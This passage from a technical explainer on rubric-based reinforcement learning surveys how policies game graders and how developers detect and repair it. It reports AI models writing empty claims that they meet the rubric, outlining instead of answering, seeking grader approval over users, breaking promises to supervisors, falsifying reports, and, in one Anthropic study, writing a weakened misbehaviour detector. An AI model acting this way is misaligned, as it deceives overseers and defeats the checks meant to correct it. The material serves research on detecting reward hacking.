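The most direct check is to have better graders periodically mark the policy's responses using the same rubrics. With 300 test prompts and a panel of three, each checkpoint takes 900 grading requests to expensive models. Yang and colleagues saved money by using only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as their training grader, GPT-4o-mini. They could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training response. At step 600 of their medical run, GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%. This check misses gaps in the rubric and any error that both graders make.

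Judges that compare the current policy's responses with the untrained policy's, without using the rubric, can detect what the rubric leaves out, as they did in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Each judge has to see every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of judge.

Response length is easy to record. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one. In Yang and colleagues' scientific run, every late response hit the length limit. But a longer answer can be better, and *OPD Before RL* reports that some of the extra text inspected consisted of derivations and unit checks. A planted habit such as a warm closing adds only a few words, so length would not reveal it.

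A developer can also track, without extra grading, the share of saturated groups, in which every response gets full credit. This share rises both when the policy has mastered the criteria and when it has learned to fool the grader, so the developer still has to read some responses to tell which.

Reading responses by hand can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, but a small sample may miss it. If a habit appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including it, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Reading the highest-scoring responses should improve the odds, since a habit that exploits the grading tends to be more common among them. Spotting subtle medical errors still requires a reader who knows medicine.

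### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside grader. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. At each checkpoint, the developer does the following:

1. Put the rubric for each of 300 test prompts into the policy's instructions, tell it to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and sample 10 responses per prompt.
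2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate the same average for the same response with only the user's message in view.
4. Subtract the average from step 2 from the average in step 3, and take the mean over all the responses.

In symbols, where o is a response and ℓ its average log-probability per token,

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell^{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}(o)\big]$$

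The gap's expected value is never above zero. If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were shown the rubric.

The measure works because the policy could satisfy many of the criteria from the start. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubric, but training without the rubric in the instructions never raised its score above 0.38. Real progress should therefore narrow the gap between the policy's ordinary answers and the ones it writes with the rubric. If the policy is mostly learning to exploit the grader's mistakes, its answers move in some other direction and the gap stops narrowing.

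Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that climb for most of a run will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, since the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run. With the weak grader, the gap then levelled off or widened again, while with the strong grader it kept closing until the end.

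Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on larger policies. The two peaks coincided at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at step 200 for the 14-billion one, and were 75 steps apart for the 32-billion one. The exact match at 7 billion is probably partly luck, because the panel's curve is almost flat there. Another table in the paper lists its value as 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350.

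A developer can use the gap for early stopping, which means ending the run, or going back to a saved checkpoint, once quality stops improving. In the three medical runs with the weak grader, the panel reward at the checkpoint where the gap peaked was at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's. Where the training reward peaked, it was between 0.45% and 1.81% below. Using the gap led to better checkpoints, but the differences were small in these runs. The developer also has to keep earlier checkpoints, because a peak is visible only after it has passed.

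Length doesn't explain the result, since responses grew most in the runs where the gap stalled. A decline in the rubric-guided answers would have closed the gap, but they didn't get worse during training. The panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the medical run with the weak grader.

The measure's main weakness is that it takes the rubric as its standard. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing while judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained policy. The measure could also fail if a policy responds to a visible rubric by claiming to satisfy it. The gap would then close as the policy learned to make those claims without seeing the rubric.

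### Claiming to satisfy the rubric

*OPD Before RL*, published in October 2026, tests such claims in an experiment. The researchers gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scientific questions with their rubrics, and told it to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. A smaller policy learned to imitate its answers. The policy then went through reinforcement learning without seeing the rubrics, and Qwen3-32B graded it.

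In one example, the task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The trained policy described a derivation instead of giving one, wrote that its answer was "at least 7000 words long", and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this response full marks. A policy trained by a different method wrote out the formulas and scored 0.648.

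At step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's responses for claims of this kind. In the same run, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of the prompt groups, which would look like mastery on the reward curve.

The researchers then had the same grader regrade the 3,082 of 4,096 responses that had been flagged. They instructed it to give no credit for a claim alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it passed. The mean score for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Next, they removed credit wherever the quoted text was missing from the response, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. This lowered the mean slightly further, to 0.404.

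So the grader could recognise most of the empty claims once it had suitable instructions. The new prompt banned credit for claims and required quotations, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The researchers regraded only flagged responses, so the experiment also doesn't show how much credit ordinary answers would lose under the stricter prompt. Nobody trained a policy against the stricter grader, and such a policy might learn to write false sentences that are easy to quote. Quotations also help little with criteria about the whole response, such as brevity, or about what it should leave out.

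The researchers suggest that the habit came from the larger model's answers, which may have included claims of compliance alongside real content. The policy would then have learned to make these claims by imitation, and reinforcement learning would have rewarded them. In a separate run, the researchers asked the larger model for a complete answer without telling it to maximise the score. The policy developed a different exploit in this run, writing instructions for an answer, such as "Provide a quantitative example". One such response, about computer drives, got 30 points out of 30 although it contained no quantitative example. A search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses by step 896, though it can also catch legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

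The paper's own method replaces imitation of finished answers with on-policy distillation. The policy writes its own response and learns, at each token, to match the probabilities of a larger model that can see the rubric. After the same reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's responses, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. A developer who finds claims of compliance during a run should therefore check the data used before the run as well as the grader.

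### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout (August 2026), makes the reward a less steady target by removing a random fraction of each prompt's criteria at each training step. It always keeps at least three criteria and calculates the reward from those that remain. All responses to a prompt lose the same criteria, so they remain comparable. The grader still marks the full rubric in one request, so the method needs no extra grading and the developer can log the full score.

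Criterion dropout is meant to keep a policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion often doesn't count. For example, a tidy bulleted summary might satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, but with 50% dropout it would earn that credit only about half the time.

Randomly dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies every response's expected advantage by 1 − f, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A trick that exploits one criterion therefore keeps its average advantage relative to other behavior, but that advantage becomes noisier than one spread over many criteria. Suppose one response is 6 points ahead of its group's average on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of six criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, both are 3 points ahead on average, but the standard deviation is 3 points for the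 first and about 1.2 for the second. The noisier signal should slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition that they haven't established.

By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against a habit that earns false credit on many criteria at once. If a confident tone earns undeserved credit on every criterion, the algorithm rewards it just as it would a broad improvement.

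The researchers trained policies on medical and scientific prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on separate benchmarks with different rubrics. These are the average scores, in percent, over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy | Benchmark | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA (science) | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
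| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA (science) | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA (science) | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's gains in science are substantial, but the gains in medicine may be noise. Only one configuration, the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout in medicine, was run twice, and it scored 26.2 and then 23.1. The second score is no better than the score without dropout, and the two runs differ by more than any medical gain in the table.

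On the training prompts, the full-rubric reward stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline. The researchers take this as evidence that dropout does not hurt performance in the training domain. But the evidence is weak because the policies had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reward.

Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, compared with 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Its best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, ten points above its average late in training with dropout. Early stopping would have helped much more than dropout in that run, provided the developer had a grader good enough to find the peak.

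A dropout rate of 60% did slightly worse than no dropout in medicine, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what mattered. The same problem can occur at low rates when the rubric is short. If one step drops the emergency-help criterion from the chest-pain rubric, response D, which gives false reassurance, scores 5 of the remaining 9 points, and response C, which gives sound advice, scores 4. The errors should average out over many steps, but a developer may not want to reward D even occasionally. Yang and colleagues suggest setting the rate to zero for criteria that must always count, but they haven't tested this.

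Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. One medical rubric in the paper has three criteria about an elbow injury becoming rare after a certain age. With independent 50% dropout, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time. In the reported comparisons, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where an earlier pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

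### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout leaves the rubric's faults in place. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, meant to find and repair them before training starts. A language model tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. For the chest-pain rubric, such an answer could score 14 out of 14 by recommending emergency help, listing the warning signs and causes, and avoiding false reassurance, but then tell the user to take a dangerous dose of someone else's heart medicine.

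An attack succeeds only if the grader awards full marks and a separate judge, without access to the rubric or the score, confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. The method accepts the change if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted change.

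The researchers measured how often the rubrics gave the higher score to the better of two responses, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written directly from the prompt were right 70.1% of the time, the best competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defects. Most of the improvement therefore depended on revising the rubrics against a concrete bad answer. The rubrics grew only slightly, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark.

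The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 user prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every one that adjusted for response length or style. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best competing method won 40.0% of comparisons to RubricArmor's 39.6% before the adjustment for length, but 31.9% to 33.6% after it, which suggests that the competing method's policy depended more on long answers.

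Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems right because they compared finished policies and didn't track whether the training grader's scores diverged from a stronger grader's during the runs. The same model also served as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't detect will survive every round. Mild padding may survive too, since a wordy answer doesn't fail its task outright. The repeated model calls increase the compute needed for each rubric, but only once, before training.

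### Penalties for gaming and stronger graders

A developer who already knows a trick can write a criterion against it. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, *AdvancedIF* (He and colleagues, 2025) reported that policies produced stray artefacts and long self-evaluations that fooled the grader, and proposed criteria to penalise them. Yang and colleagues describe this method as adding the same fixed set of negative criteria to every rubric, and object to the work of writing them. That seems little work for a list that applies to every prompt. A more serious limitation is that a fixed list covers only tricks somebody has already noticed. For example, the answer outlines in *OPD Before RL* would pass a criterion that penalised only claims of compliance.

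The penalty could come from a keyword search instead of a language model, so that claims of compliance wouldn't help a response avoid it. But once the search affects the reward, training pushes the policy to avoid the keywords, perhaps by rewording the claims. The developer then needs another check that doesn't affect the reward to see whether the behaviour has stopped.

Replacing a weak grader addresses false credit more generally. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with the strong grader ended with a higher HealthBench score than the policy trained with the weak grader reached at its peak. Early stopping can preserve the gains from training with a weak grader, but the policy still misses those a better grader would have produced. A developer who can't afford to use a strong grader on every response can still use one to choose the checkpoint.

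| Symptom | Likely fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader's score rises while a stronger grader's score stalls or falls on the same rubric | The training grader gives false credit | Return to the stronger grader's best checkpoint, then replace the training grader |
| The self-internalization gap stops closing while the reward rises | Probably false credit | Pause and have a panel grade the saved checkpoints |
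| Stronger graders approve with the rubric, but judges without it prefer the untrained policy | The rubric omits something important | Read the losing responses and repair the rubric |
| Responses grow much longer and contain more errors | The rubric rewards additions and barely penalises padding or mistakes | Add precision to the reward |
| Most groups get full credit | The policy has mastered the criteria, or the grader accepts empty claims | Read a sample and regrade it with quotations required |
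| Responses praise themselves or outline an answer without giving it | The grader accepts claims or plans as content | Require quotations, and search the earlier training data for the same habit |
| Late responses to different prompts share one template | The policy exploits generic criteria | Stop earlier, or try Block Dropout |

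## How a rewarded habit spreads beyond the graded cases

Every remedy in that table applies to graded prompts. A habit rewarded on those prompts can also appear in answers that no grader scored, because a language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt. An update that makes a phrase more probable in one setting can make it more probable in others.

A toy model helps explain why the reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose a developer rewards a playful tone only when the model's instructions ask for a playful persona, and playful answers often contain a certain unusual word. Let p be the probability that an answer contains the word, and let s be 1 when the persona instructions are present and 0 when they are absent:

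$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c\,s$$

Here b is the model's general tendency to use the word, and c is the extra tendency that the instructions add. The grader scores only answers with s = 1, where the probability depends on b + c. Raising b earns as much reward as raising c, so gradient-based training with a single learning rate raises both by the same amount. If training triples the odds of the word with the persona, the odds without it rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A real network has billions of parameters that don't divide so neatly, but it has the same problem, because a reward that applies only to the persona can't penalise the word anywhere else.

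### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a case of this kind through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look especially alarming at the time, but a few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger one.

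This time, mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its responses had about 78 times as many mentions each, on average, as the rest of ChatGPT's. Still, a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality.

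Instructions to be playful could explain some of this without any fault in training. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the difference in scores was.

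A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the word itself. OpenAI could have tested this by deleting the creature from responses and rescoring them. Either way, the effect on the policy is much the same, because the update reinforces everything in a high-scoring response, including the creature.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But when it tracked the two words over training, it found that they had also become more common without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. In the toy model, that happens when almost all of the change goes into b, the general tendency. A word that went from 3% to 8.5% of Nerdy answers would go from 0.04% to 0.12% of the others, an increase that is easy to miss in any single conversation.

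### The loop through training data

The habit also spread through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, the tic becomes more common in the model's output, and that output goes into the fine-tuning data. The model then produces the tic even more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

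Reuse alone shouldn't make a word more common, because a model that imitates a random sample of its own answers should use the word about as often as before. For the word to spread, the selection has to favour it. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain the word, and the answers that a developer selects are 1.5 times as likely to contain it as the average answer. The share is then 1.5% after one round of faithful imitation and 3.4% after three. A grader with a mild preference for the word could therefore have a large effect over several generations of models, even if each generation looked only slightly odder than the last.

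Reuse can also remove the context that made the habit appropriate. If a developer stores a Nerdy answer without the Nerdy instructions and trains on it, the model learns to write that way by default. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

### The fixes, and what remains unclear

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction against it to Codex's prompt for the model.

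That instruction only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the creatures back. The episode also shows that a correction can take a long time to arrive when model generations overlap, because the next model may already have learned a habit by the time a developer has traced it in the current one.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that produced the Nerdy reward was a language model with a rubric, a reward model trained on comparisons, or something else. The habit could spread through shared parameters and reused data with any of these graders, but a rubric is easier to correct than a reward model.

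The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is good but circumstantial. The concentration of mentions in Nerdy responses and the result of the reward audit make the Nerdy reward the most likely source. But OpenAI reports no comparison run without that reward. Mentions would also have risen both with and without the Nerdy instructions if some other reward had favoured whimsical language everywhere, or if the fine-tuning data already contained a lot of it. OpenAI could settle this by training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and comparing their answers to ordinary prompts. GPT-5.5 doesn't settle it, because its training may have included both the reward and the contaminated data.

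OpenAI could track the habit by searching for an unusual word. The confident tone that ARGO found one reward model favouring could spread in the same way, but it couldn't be counted with a keyword search. A developer can still copy OpenAI's comparison by keeping a set of prompts to which a given reward doesn't apply, sampling answers to them at each checkpoint, and measuring any suspected habit on both those prompts and the graded ones.

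### Learning to pursue the grader's approval

The goblin habit was a fixed behaviour that turned up in new places. Training can also teach a policy the more flexible habit of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns a high grade.

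Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to mark every difficult software test as "skip" is hacking its reward, but it may have no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. In one example from the study, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model gave an even number to satisfy the grader.

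Further training may not remove this tendency. Penalising bad behaviour might teach a reward-seeking model only that this grader penalises it in this setting. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval gives the same answers as one that pursues the developer's intention. To distinguish them, the researchers had to make what the grader rewarded differ from what the developer intended.

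### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A capable model may recognise a test if the prompt says that the grader prefers one thing and the user another. When the researchers tried such a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and submitted the code that users were said to prefer. They therefore changed what the model believed beforehand by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as style guides, training manuals and meeting transcripts, that presented a made-up fact as true. The documents described what each party preferred but never how an AI model behaved, since the model could otherwise have copied that behaviour regardless of what the grader preferred.

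Teaching a model about the grader alone didn't work either. A model that learns graders reward a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a style, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

The final method uses two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader rewards a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and that users prefer the alternative, single ones. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same tasks, and the researchers measure how often each copy uses f:

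$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: } f,\ \text{users: not } f) - R(\text{grader: not } f,\ \text{users: } f)$$

R is the share of answers that contain f. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −100. If the documents only made quotation marks more salient, both copies would change equally and the gap would be zero. When averaging over features and tests, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, because the rate of a feature that already appears in nearly every answer has little room to increase.

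The researchers first tried the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please graders favored them over users by 81 points on one coding feature. But the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on the other three tests. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but the method still didn't recover the known answer in those cases.

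A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the same coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose with cheating, from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning that trick alone would not explain the larger gaps. Redwood also had the impression that the gpt-oss model learned reward-seeking faster.

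### Growth during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding features and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

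On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other parties, while the gaps between those parties changed much less. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but results were mixed on a test with ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises.

The researchers examined several explanations for the growth separately and concluded that none accounted for it. One was that a later checkpoint might absorb the documents better, which would enlarge any preference it already had. The small changes in the other pairings don't fully rule this out alone, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however much it had absorbed.

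### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but then can't complete the coding task without it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

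| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so the model was already breaking its promises. The belief that graders reward completion had little effect on this, while the belief that graders reward honesty mostly stopped it. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

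For a developer, the 9% is at least as worrying as the 87%. A model that keeps its promises only when it thinks the grader checks for honesty could pass an honesty test it recognises and still break promises elsewhere. Adding "the response is honest" to a rubric would improve the score without showing whether the model also keeps its promises when it doesn't expect that check.

The percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the checkpoints had no safety training. All four checkpoints came from a single run. The researchers instilled the beliefs artificially and had to revise the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. On an unfamiliar model, a gap near zero could therefore mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to instill the beliefs. Most of the tasks were short, and models recalled the documents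 less reliably in more complex settings.

The study is also only indirectly relevant to rubrics, because its documents described a grader for code and the two cheating models had learned from unit tests. A policy trained against a written rubric has similar opportunities to learn what earns credit, and perhaps more, since rubrics reward visible features such as disclaimers. But the study did not measure whether rubric training increases reward-seeking.

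### How far the spread reaches

Two experiments by Anthropic had different results outside graded tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one from 2025, in which a model that learned to cheat in programming environments also began to deceive and sabotage. When asked to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

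Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (August 2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the most exploitable training environments it could find. This model cheated often on graded tasks. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it was no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the prompt said the task would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader, Anthropic could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.

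The models and their training differed, so comparing them can't show why the cheating spread further in one than in the other. But in both, the bad behaviour depended on the setting, and a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed much of it.

Anthropic also found in the 2025 experiment that the model learned much less deception and sabotage when the training instructions presented the cheating as permitted. Strict warnings against cheating made both worse. According to The Decoder, the theory is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with other harmful behaviour. The permission doesn't correct the reward, which still favours cheating.

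Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, listed GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of runs over 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. The rates also depend on which scenarios are used. On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the lowest rate was 11%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These rates include cheating from any cause, so they can't distinguish a model with a few learned tricks from one that pursues whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

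## When and how rubrics are revised

OpenAI dealt with the goblins partly by removing the reward that favoured them. When the reward comes from a written rubric, a developer can often just rewrite the criterion that caused the problem, which is less drastic.

A criterion may need rewriting when experts disagree with the grader's verdicts on it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. The wording "considers the patient's location" would invite that mistake, while "asks for the patient's location" might prevent it.

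Better rubric wording won't fix every wrong verdict. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the relevant criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of its original credits, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two graders gave 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Removing the required content therefore made only a modest difference to GPT-4o-mini's grading. A developer who finds a grader like this should replace it as well as edit the rubric.

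Criteria also stop being useful when they no longer separate the responses. *RuACT* (2026) reports that during training of Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, with eight responses per prompt, all eight met a criterion in 35.7% of cases, making it saturated, and all eight failed it in another 25.2%. Either way, the criterion cancels out of the advantage, so giving it more weight doesn't help.

A rubric may need revising when the policy does something nobody anticipated. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky, so a response that adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full marks as one that stays on the subject. A rubric may also need revising when the developer's aims change. When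 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, any standard written for it became obsolete, however well it had worked.

### Criteria drift

People often don't know all their criteria until they see some outputs, which makes it hard to get the rubric right before training. Shankar (2024) identified this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?*, in work on EvalGen, a tool for people who use language models to evaluate other models' outputs. EvalGen helps a user come up with criteria and generates several possible checks for them, either short Python programs or prompts for a grader. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of the outputs by hand, and the tool then selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

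Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were. Shankar calls this criteria drift. Some criteria appeared to depend on the outputs people had seen, so they couldn't have been written in advance. This is a problem for any method that treats criteria as independent of the outputs being graded.

Suppose a physician writes the criterion "explains possible causes" for the chest-pain prompt. A later response lists thirty causes and puts heart attack nineteenth. The physician realises that the order matters, and marks down a ten-item list that would have passed earlier that day. The grades given before and after this change follow different standards. If a developer combines them into one set of trusted verdicts, even a perfectly consistent grader will seem unreliable when checked against them. The physician should regrade the earlier responses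 once the criterion is settled.

Standards can also drift for the worse. Someone who has read a hundred flattering responses may stop noticing the flattery. Someone who has read only one policy's outputs will tend to write criteria about faults that the next policy may not share.

### Semantic drift

A criterion can also change in effect while its text stays the same. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift and give three causes. The responses may change, so that early in training "factually accurate" separates sound answers from badly wrong ones, and later it separates answers that differ only in minor details. The policy may learn to satisfy the wording without the intent. In systems that train the grader alongside the policy, the grader may also change.

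They propose to measure the drift of criterion c<sub>k</sub> by scoring a fixed set of responses at the start and again at training step t:

$$\text{Drift}(c_k,t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

Here s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>t</sub> are the criterion's scores at the two times and corr is their correlation. A large drop in correlation would prompt the developer to write a new rubric or ask people to audit the old one. Shan and Shao say that nobody has yet validated the measure empirically.

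A more basic limitation is that the measure can detect a changing grader but not the other two causes. If the responses and the grader stay the same, the scores do too, apart from random variation, and the drift is close to zero no matter how much the policy has changed. Detecting those causes requires trusted verdicts on the policy's new responses. The measure also misses a grader that becomes uniformly more lenient, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlation at 1. A developer could catch that by also tracking the average score.

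### People edit the rubric between runs

The simplest way to revise a rubric is to finish a training run, read what went wrong and edit the text before the next run. A developer might do it like this:

1. Sample responses from the trained policy. Have experts mark each criterion and judge the response as a whole, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
2. Collect the cases where the experts and the grader disagree, and the cases where a response passes the rubric but the experts would reject it.
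3. Find the cause of each. If the criterion is clear and the experts agree with one another, the grader is at fault and the text can stay. If the wording allows both readings, rewrite it. If every verdict is right but the response is still bad, add a criterion or change the weights. If the experts disagree among themselves, they need to settle the standard first.
4. Regrade the same responses with the edited rubric, then train again.

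The developer could change the criterion to "names at least two warning signs, such as pain spreading to the arm or jaw" so that the grader stops crediting chest-pain response C for merely alluding to the warning signs. This removes the ambiguity, but it also raises the standard, since a response that names one sign now fails. A developer can easily make such a change while believing that it only clarifies the criterion.

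With this method, a person decides what each disagreement means, which should help keep the rubric close to its purpose. The drawback is delay, because the policy can exploit a fault in the rubric until the run ends. EvalGen automates part of the work by choosing among candidate checks, but Shankar designed it for evaluation, so it doesn't measure how much an edit would improve a trained policy.

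### A model adds criteria during the run

Rezaei and colleagues had a language model add criteria while training was under way. Their method, OnlineRubrics, keeps the original human-written rubric and does the following for each prompt at each training step:

1. Sample eight responses from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, which is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.
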